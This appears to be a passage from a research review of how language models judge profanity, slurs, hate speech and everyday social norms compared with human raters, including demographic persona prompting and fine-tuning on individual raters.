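Language models also give too much weight to swearing, which researchers had noticed before anyone tested the word "you". Dönmez, Vu and Falenska (2024), in *Please note that I'm just an AI*, asked sixteen models whether posts from Reddit, Twitter and hate sites were offensive, and compared the answers with labels from three human raters per post. They separated the 1,522 posts with profanity from 1,043 posts that had no profanity but contained a word from a published list of words associated with stereotypes.

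The raters called profane posts offensive more often than other posts, so a good model should react to profanity to some extent. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did best of the sixteen models, but they relied on profanity considerably more than the raters did and missed some of the offensive posts in the stereotype group. A post can express a stereotype without profanity, as does one in the collection that jokes about hanging gay men in Saudi Arabia. The smallest model, OPT-IML-1.3B, called almost nothing offensive unless it contained profanity, so it behaved much like the swear-word rule in the first section.

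Profane posts may differ from clean ones in other ways (they may be angrier), so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the swearing. In *Profanity as a cue*, Ye, Song and colleagues (2026) edited the swear words in sentences from HateCheck, a test set for hate speech detectors, and tested four open models of moderate size. When they blanked out the swear word in harmless sentences such as "The fucking train is late again", accuracy rose sharply, often to nearly 100%. When they added a swear word to the end of clean, harmless sentences, accuracy fell sharply, especially for the larger models. Nobody rated the edited sentences, but adding a swear word to the end of a harmless sentence doesn't make it express hatred of a group, so labelling it hateful is a clear error.

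Blanking out the profanity in hateful sentences also lowered accuracy. This is weaker evidence because, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge, the edit can remove part of what made the sentence hateful. When they asked the models to reason step by step, larger models tended to make fewer errors and smaller ones more. But they also told the models to check for profanity first, so this was a poor test of whether reasoning helps. Llama Guard 3, a model trained specially for moderation, was affected less by the edits, so the over-reaction isn't inevitable.

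### The same slur from different speakers

Slurs are a harder test than swear words because the same slur can be hostile or friendly. Some members of a group reclaim a slur that others have used against them, and use it among themselves to express pride or closeness. A person who considers what the speaker is doing will often judge the two uses differently, but a program that only spots words must treat them alike.

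Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, tested this with 109 tweets by people who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles, such as one wishing for "another queer coworker". The researchers replaced the slur in each tweet with others to make several versions. Six transgender and non-binary raters judged whether the versions were harmful, first assuming that the author belonged to the group the slur targets and then assuming that the author did not. The language models did worst on tweets whose wording suggested that the author belonged to the group. Their F1 scores on these tweets were at most 0.24 and improved only a little when the prompt explained how to reason about the author's identity.

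That score probably understates how well the models did. Dorn and colleagues gave their raters a definition under which most kinds of harm required an author from outside the group. Few tweets by insiders could therefore count as harmful, and F1 is low whenever false alarms outnumber a handful of true cases. The raters also didn't have to decide for themselves whether the author's group mattered, because the definition already included it.

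Perspective, the Google service described in the last section, has no information about a post's author. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, a homophobic slur and "bitch". Six to nine raters from the relevant community said whether they would want each post reported as hate speech, again for both kinds of author. Chance and colleagues then measured the average gap between Perspective's score for a post and the share of raters who wanted it reported.

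| | Raters suppose an in-group author | Raters suppose an out-group author |
|---|---|---|
| N-word | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Homophobic slur | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| "Bitch" | 0.18 | 0.22 |

Perspective's scores for posts containing the n-word are close to what Black raters want when the author is not Black, but far from it when the author is Black. No post with the n-word scored below 0.40. The errors on the homophobic slur don't depend on the author in this way, and some are cruder. For a post about smoking twenty cigarettes at once, which used the British slang word for them, Perspective's score was 0.70 higher than the share of raters who would report it.

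### Davidson's simulated posts

Newer models can read images as well as text, so they can see a profile picture and a name. In *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations* (2025), the sociologist Thomas Davidson tested whether this information changes models' decisions about slurs in the way it changes people's. He ran a series of conjoint experiments on models including OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini and several that anyone can download.

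The posts in Davidson's (2025) *AI Reasoning Effort Mirrors Human Decision Time on Content Moderation Tasks* look like screenshots from X, formerly Twitter. A program assembled them from six attributes.

| Attribute | Versions |
|---|---|
| Slur | None, generic insult, sexist, homophobic, racist, reclaimed, anti-White |
| Cursing | Present or absent |
| Text | 50 messages about sports, politics, entertainment, work or everyday life |
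| Author | 50 profiles: Black women, Black men, White women, White men, anonymous accounts |
| Reply | None, agreeing, disagreeing |
| Likes | 0 to 5, or 25 to 50 |

The versions combine to make 210,000 different posts (7 × 2 × 50 × 50 × 3 × 2). The racist slur is the n-word in its usual spelling, and the reclaimed one is the n-word spelled with a final "a". Readers have to infer the author's race from a computer-generated face and a first name that Americans strongly associate with one race, because the posts don't state it.

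The human participants were 1,854 American adults. Each saw about fifteen pairs of posts and chose which post in each pair was more likely to violate a written policy, which Davidson took from X. The policy forbids direct attacks on people because of their race, sexual orientation, religion and so on, and it makes no exception for authors who belong to the group that a slur targets. A person or model that judges a Black author's use of the reclaimed slur more leniently is therefore applying a norm from outside the policy.

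### Estimating the effect of an attribute

In a forced choice between two posts, the natural measure is how often people choose posts with a given attribute. Write $\bar C(s,a)$ for the share of posts with slur $s$ and author $a$ that people picked as the likelier violation. The effect of showing a White author instead of a Black one, for that slur, is

$$\bar C(s,\text{White})-\bar C(s,\text{Black})$$

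Everything else is random, including the rival posts, so a difference too large for chance must come from the author's profile.

The following numbers are invented. They show the share of posts chosen by people and by two models.

| | Reclaimed slur, White author | Reclaimed slur, Black author | No slur, White author | No slur, Black author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75% | 60% | 20% | 20% |
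| Model A | 67.5% | 67.5% | 20% | 20% |
| Model B | 75% | 60% | 27.5% | 12.5% |

Averaged over the two kinds of author, the reclaimed slur raises a post's chance of being chosen from 20% to 67.5% in every row, so a study that looked only at the effect of slurs would conclude that both models match people perfectly. But when the post contains the slur, having a White author raises that chance by 15 percentage points for people and not at all for Model A, which responds only to the word. Model B matches the 15-point increase but also applies it when there is no slur, whereas people in this example consider race only when the slur makes it relevant.

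The useful quantity is the effect of the author's race on ratings when the slur is present, minus its effect when the slur is absent. This difference is 15 points for people and zero for both models.

### Where models follow people and where they don't

The larger and more advanced models in Davidson's experiments made context-sensitive decisions that closely matched the participants' decisions. An earlier study of GPT-4o alone, *Auditing multimodal large language models for context-aware content moderation*, reported that the model agreed particularly well with people on the norms for reclaimed slurs. GPT-4o took the author's race into account when deciding whether racist language or a reclaimed slur violated the policy.

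GPT-4o treated the same text differently depending on who appeared to have written it. A program that used only the words of the text could not do that, so this result rules out the simplest form of the surface hypothesis for GPT-4o.

However, the match was far from complete. Davidson found that biases connected with the author's demographic group and with particular words were still pervasive, especially in smaller models. Model B has a demographic bias. Treating a curse as a sign of hate is an example of a word bias, which is why Davidson randomised cursing separately from slurs. The word "fucking" appears in half of the posts, but it doesn't by itself attack anyone's race or religion.

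In *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Ng and colleagues (2024) had four models label 3,000 sentences as hateful or not, then label them again with a phrase such as "The Indian person said" in front. With an African-American speaker, 24.0% of the labels from Llama-3-8B changed, compared with 3.7% for the much larger Llama-3-70B from the same company. But 12.7% of the smaller model's labels also changed with a British speaker, so around half of its changes may have come from turning the sentence into a quotation, whoever was speaking. The larger model changed 3.2% of its labels with a British speaker, so the particular ethnicity hardly mattered.

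Large models were less consistent when Malik and colleagues rewrote the sentences in dialect. GPT-4-turbo changed 2.3% of its labels when told that the speaker was African-American and 8.5% when the sentence itself was in an imitation of African-American English. Some of these changes may be correct, because Llama-3-8B wrote the imitations and didn't always keep the meaning. In an imitation of British English, it turned a wish to shoot some children into a suggestion that "a good ol' fashioned British bashing" would sort them out. Malik and colleagues checked samples and thought the rewrites kept the meaning, but threatening to shoot someone is surely worse than suggesting a bashing.

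In Davidson's experiments, prompting could make the models more sensitive to context but could not eliminate that sensitivity, so a company could not get a model to apply the same rule to every author just by instructing it. Claude Haiku's reaction to "you" was similarly resistant to instructions.

Some models responded especially strongly to visual signs of identity. Davidson's public files for the study, *multimodal-llms-for-content-moderation-replication*, include separate sets of posts labelled "faceless" and "nameless", so the picture's influence can be separated from the name's. For GPT-4o, the earlier study found that pictures and text together led to more nuanced decisions than either did alone. This seems reasonable, since a first name is weak evidence of someone's race and a face adds to it. But a profile picture may not show the author, and a model that relies heavily on it will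 make mistakes about real accounts that it would not make in an experiment where face and name always agree.

The forced choice is also limited because participants said which of two posts was worse, but not whether either was bad enough to remove. A model could rank every pair as people do and still flag far too many posts when given them one at a time, as Haiku did with the news comments.

### Thinking longer about the same pairs

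Davidson's second study used the same pairs to compare how much effort people and models put into each choice. It measured people's effort by the time until their first click, which had a median of 11.2 seconds, and models' effort by the number of reasoning tokens (words or pieces of words) they generated before answering. The models were OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4, all among the best available in mid-2025.

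The method for estimating an effect is the same as above, but with effort in place of choices. The estimate compares the average effort on pairs where both posts had the same slur, or neither had one, with the average on all other pairs. The token counts are approximate.

| | Extra effort when the slurs matched | Compared with median effort |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.5 seconds | 40% more |
| o3 | 260 tokens | 100% more |
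| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 480 tokens | 60% more |
| Grok 4 | 2,000 tokens | 280% more |

More generally, people took longer to judge the pairs on which models generated more reasoning. Each one-standard-deviation increase in Grok's reasoning tokens was associated with 1.24 more seconds of human time, and results for the other two models were similar. Davidson concludes that people and models find the same cases difficult, and suggests that both switch from quick rules of thumb to slower deliberation when the obvious cue isn't enough to decide.

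The first conclusion is well supported, but timing cannot establish the second. A program with a ranked list of slurs and a few tie-breaking rules would show the same pattern as the people and the models, without any grasp of what a slur does to someone. It would compare the two slurs and stop if one ranked higher. If they were the same, it would check the other attributes one by one, which would take longer.

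Much of the overall relationship could also come from the matching slurs alone. About one pair in seven has matching slurs, and on those pairs people take 4.5 seconds longer while Grok's token count is about 1.1 standard deviations higher. If human time and Grok's effort had nothing else in common, the expected slope would be

$$4.5 \times 1.1 \times \tfrac{1}{7}\times\tfrac{6}{7}\approx 0.6$$

seconds per standard deviation, or about half of the 1.24 that Davidson found. Some of the rest probably comes from pairs whose slurs differ but are about equally offensive, since these also took longer. It would be more interesting to know whether people and models slow down over the same pairs when the slurs already match. There the slur can't decide the question, and any remaining agreement would have to come from something else in the posts.

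Gemini was the only one of the three whose reasoning Davidson could read at the time. When two posts were equally offensive, it typically wrote that both violated the policy and then discussed other factors, such as whether the post attacked a person or made a statement about a group, who wrote it, and how many likes it had. This resembles what a careful moderator would do, but Davidson notes that such text doesn't always reflect how a model reached its decision.

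The human participants were fastest when one post had a racist or homophobic slur and the other was innocuous. This suggests that here too people started with the surface wording, often looking for the slur and needing little else.

### Praise that contains a slur

In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) generated more than 1.3 million sentences about 125 groups and ran them through seven moderation systems. Most of the sentences were hateful, but 318,750 were positive. Some of the positive ones contained a slur that conflicted with the rest of the wording, as in "All [slur] are great people."

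The systems gave very different scores to positive sentences with racial slurs, especially slurs against Black people. On a scale where 1 is the most hateful, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores ran from 0.855 to 0.998, while those from OpenAI's moderation service, a purpose-built classifier, ran from 0.018 to 0.142. Fasching and Lelkes suggest that Claude treats a slur as harmful whatever the context, while OpenAI's service gives more weight to the positive sentiment.

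Claude's answer may be the better one here, even though it looks like a reaction to the slur alone. People who admire a group don't usually refer to it by the worst available slur, and many readers would find the compliment insulting or sarcastic. OpenAI's service could equally be reacting to a surface feature, the words of praise. It also gave scores of around 0.03 to positive sentences about members of the Ku Klux Klan. Mistral's moderation service scored those sentences above 0.99, perhaps because it reacts to any mention of the Klan.

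Human ratings would help to decide between these readings, but the study had none. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, Fasching and Lelkes are now comparing the systems with human perceptions. But the sentences have no author, so raters would have to imagine one, and they might imagine different people. The study does show that language models differ in how they rate slurs, so a good match between GPT-4o and human raters would not be evidence about Claude.

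### Is the author's race just another shortcut?

A sceptic can accept all of Davidson's results and still argue that the models rely on surface features. Americans have argued online for decades about who may use the n-word, and a model trained on those arguments could easily learn that the slur is acceptable from a Black author and unacceptable from a White one. It could apply this rule to an author's face and name as mechanically as a simpler program applies a rule about swear words.

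People use the author's race too. Davidson's participants did so even though the policy did not tell them to. Raters in the study by Chance and colleagues were generally less willing to report the n-word and the homophobic slur when they supposed the author was an insider, although the question invited them to think about this. Who is speaking is part of what makes a slur an attack, so using race as a cue is not a mistake in itself, and a model that ignored the author would miss something that matters.

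But this reply only shows that the model and the raters use the same cue, and they could still use it differently. Chance and colleagues found that the author's group made little difference to raters who considered a post derogatory, while raters who thought the slur expressed pride were more likely to change their decision. These patterns were not statistically significant, because the samples were small, but they make sense. If a Black author used the n-word to abuse another Black person, few people would excuse it because of the author's race, but a rule that considered only the slur and the author's race would.

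Davidson's posts can't show whether a model makes this distinction. He had GPT-4 draft fifty messages general enough to fit any of the slurs, so that the attributes could vary independently. As a result, no attribute records whether the slur is affectionate or contemptuous. An experiment could add one by placing the same slur, from the same author, in a warm message and a cruel one. This would distinguish a model that has only learned who may say the word from one whose ratings also depend on how the speaker uses it.

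There is some evidence that guessing an author's identity helps little by itself. Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, built a detector of reclaimed slurs that first learned to predict whether an author belonged to the LGBTQ+ community. On Italian and Spanish posts, it did about as well as a standard text classifier without this step. Either the guesses were poor or the wording already contained most of the information they could add.

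Using human raters as the standard is also difficult because they often disagree about reclaimed slurs. Chance and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement and also works with more than two raters. When raters from the same community decided whether to report posts by a supposed insider, alpha was between 0.17 and 0.20 for all three slurs. Two of these raters gave opposite labels to a tweet about women wanting "a lemonade moment" because one recognised a reference to Beyoncé and the other thought it was nonsense. A model that matches the average of 1,854 Americans may therefore match the views of hardly any individual Black or gay readers.

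## Imitating particular raters and groups of raters

People's beliefs about racism predict their ratings of racist posts far better than their race does. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans how offensive and how racist they found 15 short posts. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people without swearing ("I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference"), five contained harmless swearing, and five were in African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans. The participants also answered questions about their attitudes, including a standard scale of racist beliefs that covers resentment of minorities and denial of racial inequality.

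The higher people scored on that scale, the less offensive they found the prejudiced posts. The correlation was −0.51, and squaring it shows that these beliefs account for about 26% of the variation between raters. Race accounts for only about 1%, with Black raters giving the posts an average of 3.85 out of 5 and White raters 3.59. Part of the link with beliefs is nearly circular. For example, the writer of one post dismisses anti-Black racism as not "that big of a deal", and people who agree are unlikely to take offence.

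But raters' attitudes were also related to how they judged posts that expressed no view about race. People with more traditional values found swearing more offensive (a correlation of 0.25). In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, and conservatives rated those in African American English as more offensive and more racist than liberals did. Black and White raters in the first study did not differ in how offensive they found the dialect.

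The average rating of a post therefore depends on who rates it, and a model can match an average by reproducing the ratings of one group. Sap and colleagues tested whether Perspective, the Google service described earlier, agreed more with some raters than others. Its scores for anti-Black posts correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on the racist-beliefs scale, and at 0.17 with those of people who scored low. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and they describe the analysis as a pilot.

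### Closer to White raters than to Black raters

*Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2025) looked for such leanings in language models, using about 220,000 ratings from five datasets of offensive or hateful language, one of them from *Annotators with Attitudes*. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Solar, a small open model, answered the same questions as the raters, with prompts that mentioned no group.

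By the single-rater benchmark the models did well. On three of the datasets they generally matched the pooled ratings better than an individual rater did, although Solar did poorly on one of these, and on the other two they were competitive. Alipour and colleagues then averaged the ratings of each demographic group separately and correlated each set of averages with the models' answers. The only difference that appeared in all five datasets was between Black and White raters. These are the correlations for GPT-4o mini:

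| Dataset | Black raters | White raters |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators with Attitudes | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| NLPositionality | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| POPQUORN | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 0.45 | 0.59 |

Other differences came and went. The models were closer to women than to men in four datasets and closer to men in the fifth.

Some of the apparently large gaps in the table may come from averaging. White raters supply most of the ratings in every dataset, so their averages include more people and are less noisy. In POPQUORN, a set of ratings from a representative sample of Americans, a comment has roughly seven White raters and, if it has any Black raters, about two.

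The correlation formula divides by the standard deviation, or spread, of each set of ratings. If Black raters' averages rise with the model's ratings as steeply as White raters' do but scatter more, the divisor grows while the top of the formula stays the same, so the correlation falls. Sun, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*, report standard deviations for POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings of 0.79 for White raters' averages and 1.27 for Black raters'. Scaling White raters' correlation of 0.67 by these figures gives an expected correlation for Black raters of 0.67 × 0.79 / 1.27 = 0.42, which matches the table. The same calculation for Asian raters gives 0.46, and the actual figure is 0.48. These estimates are rough, because the averages cover different sets of comments and the extra scatter might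 reflect real differences of opinion. Still, the POPQUORN gap is about what one would expect if GPT-4o mini followed all three groups equally well.

Alipour and colleagues' other analysis avoids the problem by comparing a model's label with each individual rater's instead of averaging across raters. The labels matched about 60% of the time, and the analysis estimates how the rater's race and gender change the odds of a match. The coefficient for Black raters, compared with White ones, is −0.071. If the chance of a match starts at 60%, the odds are 1.5, and multiplying them by $e^{-0.071}$ gives 1.40, or a 58% chance.

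They then controlled for how much a comment's raters disagreed (their measure of its difficulty), how offensive a rater found the comment compared with its other raters (sensitivity), how closely the rater agreed with others of the same race and gender, and the label itself. With these controls the racial gap widened, with a coefficient of −0.118, which lowers the 60% to 57%. This may be because the models match sensitive raters more often. If Black raters are more sensitive on average, as their higher ratings in POPQUORN suggest, their sensitivity would partly hide the mismatch until the analysis controls for it.

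Models do match White raters more closely in these data, but only by about two or three labels in a hundred. Race and gender, together with the differences between datasets, explain very little of when a model matches a rater, with a fit statistic of 0.015 where 1 would be perfect. Adding the controls raises it to 0.213. Apart from the label, a comment's difficulty matters most. By the same calculation, a 60% chance of a match falls to 21% for a comment two standard deviations harder. As in the political-science tasks, some of that drop is unavoidable.

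### Telling a model whose view to take

A persona prompt tells a model to answer as a described person or member of a group would. If this worked, researchers could ask one model for the views of many groups, including those that are hard to recruit.

Sun and colleagues tested how well nine models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, could imitate groups of raters on POPQUORN's 1,500 Reddit comments and 3,718 emails. The models rated the comments for offensiveness and the emails for politeness, first with no group in the prompt and then with a group named, as in "How offensive does a White person think the following text is?" Sun and colleagues measured error as the distance between the model's rating and the named group's average rating.

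Naming White people in the prompt brought eight of the nine models closer to White raters' views of offensiveness. Naming Black people brought three models closer to Black raters, took three further away (Mistral by 0.31 points on a five-point scale) and made no clear difference to the rest. On politeness, the errors for Black raters fell for two models and rose for five. The largest improvement for Black raters, a drop of 0.18 for GPT-3.5 on offensiveness, is doubtful because GPT-3.5 gave no valid answer to 71% of those questions, compared with 1% when the prompt named no group.

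*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) also uses POPQUORN and reports that persona prompts often fail for the groups they are supposed to represent. Its remedy, which resembles the audit of toxicity trends described earlier, is to treat the model's ratings as a first guess and collect more human ratings from the groups where that guess is worst.

A model given a persona might miss a group's exact ratings but still capture where groups disagree. Piot and Parapar (2026), in *From Self to Other*, tested this with three mid-sized open models on Measuring Hate Speech, which records its raters' gender, race, religion, politics and sexuality. They left out "unsure" ratings, took each group's majority vote, and calculated Cohen's kappa between pairs of groups. Then they told each model to adopt the two identities in each pair in turn, and calculated kappa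 between its two sets of answers.

| Groups compared | People | Llama 3.1 | Nemo | Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0.14 |
| White and Black | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| Christian and atheist | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Liberal and conservative | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Straight and gay | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.29 |

Llama's and Qwen's personas disagree with each other far more than the real groups do. Llama's zero for Christians and atheists is odd, and one way to get it is for one of the two personas to give every comment the same label. Nemo looks much better, except on politics, where its liberals and conservatives are much further apart than the human ones. (That comparison covers only 96 comments.)

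Nemo's good figures are weaker evidence than they seem because kappa, as with the news comments, doesn't show which comments the disagreements are about. Nemo's personas could disagree about quite different comments from the ones that divide men and women. Another of Piot and Parapar's tests gives a reason for doubt. When they asked a persona to predict how the opposite group would rate a comment, such as a woman guessing men's reactions, Nemo's answers barely changed. Llama's answers moved closer to the other group's real votes on most of the comparisons, although Llama had done badly on the first test. None of the models did well on all the tests, which also covered whether raters judge differently when a comment targets their own group.

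### Users and non-users of Straattaal

Newer and larger models can also exaggerate group differences. Straattaal ("street language") is a variety of Dutch, used mainly by young people in cities, that mixes in words from Surinamese, Moroccan and other languages, such as *doekoe* for money. In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026) asked 83 Dutch people to rate Straattaal and Standard Dutch on 100-point sliders. One slider ran from negative to positive, and the others concerned the typical speaker's background, age, gender, class and region. Seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, answered the same questions after being told to respond as someone who uses Straattaal, as someone who doesn't, or without being given a role.

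The table shows how much more strongly non-users held each view than users did. A negative number means users held it more strongly. The human figures come from the 20 users and 42 non-users who described themselves consistently when asked twice.

| View of Straattaal, compared with Standard Dutch | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Less positive | 20.8 | 68.1 |
| Speakers have a migration background | −10.0 | 13.2 |
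| Speakers are young | −7.3 | 14.1 |
| Speakers are male | −7.9 | 21.9 |
| Speakers are of lower social class | −4.9 | 13.5 |
| Speakers live in the urban west | 11.0 | −40.8 |

Among people, only the first difference is statistically significant. The models' difference is in the same direction but more than three times as large, well outside the uncertainty range of the human figure (roughly 6 to 36 points). When answering as users, all seven models preferred Straattaal to Standard Dutch. The human users probably did not, since participants as a whole rated Straattaal 44 points lower and users were only about 21 points more favourable than non-users. In the other five rows, the models' differences are in the opposite direction to people's. This could be chance, given how few human users there were, but the human ratings do not support the models' pattern.

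When not told which group to imitate, some models closely matched people's average ratings of the two varieties. GPT-5.1's ratings correlated with those averages at 0.94, but Gemma 3 27B's correlated at only 0.37. A model can therefore match how people in general rate a variety and still be wrong about how much the ratings given by speakers of that variety differ from everyone else's.

A second task showed that models react strongly to category names. The models assigned Straattaal and Standard Dutch words to one of two first names, one typical of people with a migration background and one not. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that every choice followed the stereotype, stating the language varieties and backgrounds in the prompt raised the models' scores by 0.36. Forty people did a similar task, and the labels did not change their scores. The comparison slightly favours people, because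 they already scored 0.84 and had little room to rise. But the words and names were the same with and without the labels, so a model that fully recognised them should not have needed the labels either.

### Learning one rater's habits

Perhaps models need examples more than descriptions. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B (trained the existing model further) on about 147,000 ratings by 2,614 Americans. The ratings covered offensiveness, politeness, intimacy, sentiment and the safety of chatbot conversations. Each example paired a text with one person's rating. Some versions of the model also received the rater's age, gender, race and education, or an identification number, or both.

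When the test used new texts but raters from the training data, the demographic description improved predictions a little and the number improved them much more. Adding the description to the number brought no further gain. When the test used raters absent from the training data, the description hardly helped. This is surprising, because a model that had learned how, say, older women tend to rate offensive comments should predict a new older woman's ratings at least slightly better.

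The reason is that many descriptions fit only one person. In the offensiveness data, 17 raters are White women in their fifties with a college degree, but only one is a Black man in his sixties with a college degree, so his description works as a second identification number. Orlikowski and colleagues compared raters with unique and common profiles and found that most of the improvement came from the unique profiles, with no consistent gain for the common ones.

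The model may have learned little from the identification numbers beyond how each person uses the rating scale. Some people rarely give anything above a 1, and others use the whole scale. A model that learned only these habits would predict individuals' ratings much better than one that gave everyone the same answer, even if it had learned nothing about what each person objects to. Orlikowski and colleagues did not separate rating habits from individual objections. One way would be to subtract each rater's own average and check whether the model still predicts which comments that person finds worse than usual.

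The fine-tuned models do give some information about disagreement. A model given only the text predicts the same rating for every rater, so it can't represent a split. Orlikowski and colleagues compared each text's predicted ratings with the real ones using the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which ratings would have to move to turn one set into the other. If half the raters give a comment 1 and half give it 5, a model that predicts 3 for everyone is 2 points away, even though its mean is correct. Adding rater identification numbers reduced this distance most on the texts that raters disagreed about, although these texts remained harder to predict than the others.

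The fine-tuned model reproduces part of a split among raters by predicting different answers for people whose habits it has learned, which is different from being less certain where raters disagree. Alipour and colleagues found that models match fewer raters on divisive comments, but they recorded only the label each model chose, so a model could have chosen 3 with complete confidence when its raters chose 1 and 5. The best sign of uncertainty is still the finding from political-science coding in the first section that models disagree more with each other on texts that people disagree about.

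### A word-counting program against 27 models

More detailed personas do not seem to solve the problem either. *Can you out-predict the AI?*, an online summary of a 2026 study, describes an experiment in which 1,511 Serbians each answered a survey and reacted to 56 real social media posts. The researchers turned the survey answers into persona prompts at three levels of detail, covering age, region, politics, trust in institutions and tastes. They had 27 language models predict each person's reactions. More detailed personas barely improved accuracy, while the choice of model changed it by up to 13 percentage points.

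In the hardest test, the models predicted whether a particular person would like or dislike a post. The score was the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation $r$ applied to yes-or-no answers. GPT-5.2, the best language model, reached 0.29, below the 0.36 of a simple text classifier.

The classifier turns the persona and the post into word counts, giving more weight to words that are rare elsewhere. It then learns a number $\beta_w$ for each word and adds them up to predict the probability $p$ of a like:

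$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_w \beta_w x_w$$

Here $x_w$ is the weighted count of word $w$. In this standard form, a word in the persona raises or lowers the odds of a like by the same factor for every post. The classifier can learn that some people like most things and that some posts are popular, but not that one party's supporters like the posts its opponents dislike, because that depends on the combination of persona and post. Unless the researchers gave it such combinations as extra inputs, it ranks the posts in the same order for everybody.

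GPT-5.2's score is therefore not evidence that it inferred how a particular person would respond to a particular post, because it could have reached the same score by knowing only which posts people tend to like. The language models beat a baseline that used only demographics, but that baseline had no information about the posts.

However, the comparison doesn't show that language models can't do better, because the classifier had learned from real reactions in the study, whereas the language models had only a description of the person. Liking a post is also only partly a social judgement, since people like posts that are funny or about their football team. A better test would use only posts that divide people and measure whether a model can tell who is on which side.

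### Uninformative labels or poor imitation

Models may imitate groups so badly because they lack the judgement they are asked to imitate, or because demographic labels reveal too little about any one person for anybody to use. The human ratings strongly support the second explanation. In the first study by Sap and colleagues, race accounted for about 1% of the variation in how offensive people found prejudiced posts. Even when a model was trained on thousands of ratings with labels attached, the labels barely helped it predict the ratings of new people.

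Weak labels can explain why persona prompts fail to help, but not why they introduce errors. Someone who knows that men and women rate hateful comments much alike would give nearly the same answers for both, but Llama and Qwen gave very different ones. Persona prompts also made several of Sun and colleagues' models worse than they were without a label. These errors suggest that the models treat a group's name as a stronger cue than it is, much as Claude Haiku gave too much weight to "you".

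This still doesn't show that models lack the underlying judgement, because the human participants in these studies answered as themselves. People might also exaggerate if asked to speak for another group, particularly as the request implies that the group matters. Piot and Parapar cite earlier research that found systematic errors when both people and models predicted what another group would find offensive. A person can judge insults well and still have only a crude idea of how others would judge them. The Serbian study's website lets visitors try to predict a participant's reactions to ten posts, which is the right kind of comparison, but it is a game rather than a controlled experiment. For Straattaal, an experiment could ask non-users to answer as users and test whether they too would rate it above Standard Dutch.

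## Predicting how appropriate everyday behaviour seems

Language models estimate the views of a whole population much better than they imitate the groups within it. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) asked four models how appropriate Americans would find 555 everyday scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or playing cards in church. GPT-4.5 came closer to the average rating than any of the 555 people who had rated the scenarios. This is probably the best evidence that models have learned the judgement itself, because the ratings depend on the setting as well as the behaviour.

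### Thirty-seven behaviours in fifteen places

The ratings come from an earlier survey by some of the same researchers, *Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States* (Eriksson, Strimling and Vartanova, 2023). The survey combined 37 behaviours (including belching, reading, kissing and praying aloud) with 15 situations (such as on a bus, in class, on a date and in one's own room) to make 555 scenarios. Each participant rated 50 of them from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The gold label for a scenario is the mean of its 40 to 50 ratings.

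Every behaviour is paired with every situation, so it is hard to predict the ratings well by reacting to single words. "Kiss" averages 4.43 over the 15 situations, but people presumably rate a kiss on a date much higher than one at a job interview, so a program with a fixed score for each behaviour would be badly wrong about both.

A slightly cleverer program could also learn that some places are stricter than others, and add the two together:

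$$\text{estimate}=\text{behaviour's average}+(\text{situation's average}-\text{overall average})$$

Suppose ratings in church are 2 points below the overall average (an invented figure). Praying aloud averages 3.40, so the program would rate it 1.40 in church, even though church is the one place on the list where people go to pray aloud. A good estimate has to account for the combination of behaviour and place.

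GPT-4.5 seems to do this at least some of the time. Praying aloud in church is not among its ten largest misses, the smallest of which was 2.44 points, so its estimate for that scenario must have been reasonably close. Jigsaw puzzles aren't among the ten either. Most people would call them a pleasant pastime, but doing one has an average rating of only 3.00, barely above shouting at 2.83, probably because buses and elevators have no room for one. A model that relied on the pleasant associations of the words would overrate jigsaws nearly everywhere.

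Strimling and colleagues did not test the adding program. It might do fairly well, since people disapprove of fighting in almost any setting (the average is 0.71). Its score would show how much of the models' success depends on the combinations of behaviour and setting.

### Scoring one scenario

Strimling and colleagues prompted each model to imagine Americans rating a scenario and to estimate their average rating to two decimal places, without comment. They asked five times and averaged the answers.

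For kissing at the movies, the raters' average was 4.57 and GPT-4.5's estimate was 7.41, an error of 2.84 points. A rater who gave it 5 was off by 0.43, and one who gave it 9 was off by 4.43. GPT-4.5's mean absolute error over all the scenarios was 0.68. Each person rated only 50 scenarios, and some people may have drawn harder ones, so Strimling and colleagues also compared each person with the model on the same 50, and the results hardly changed.

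| Model | Average error | People beaten | People beaten after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
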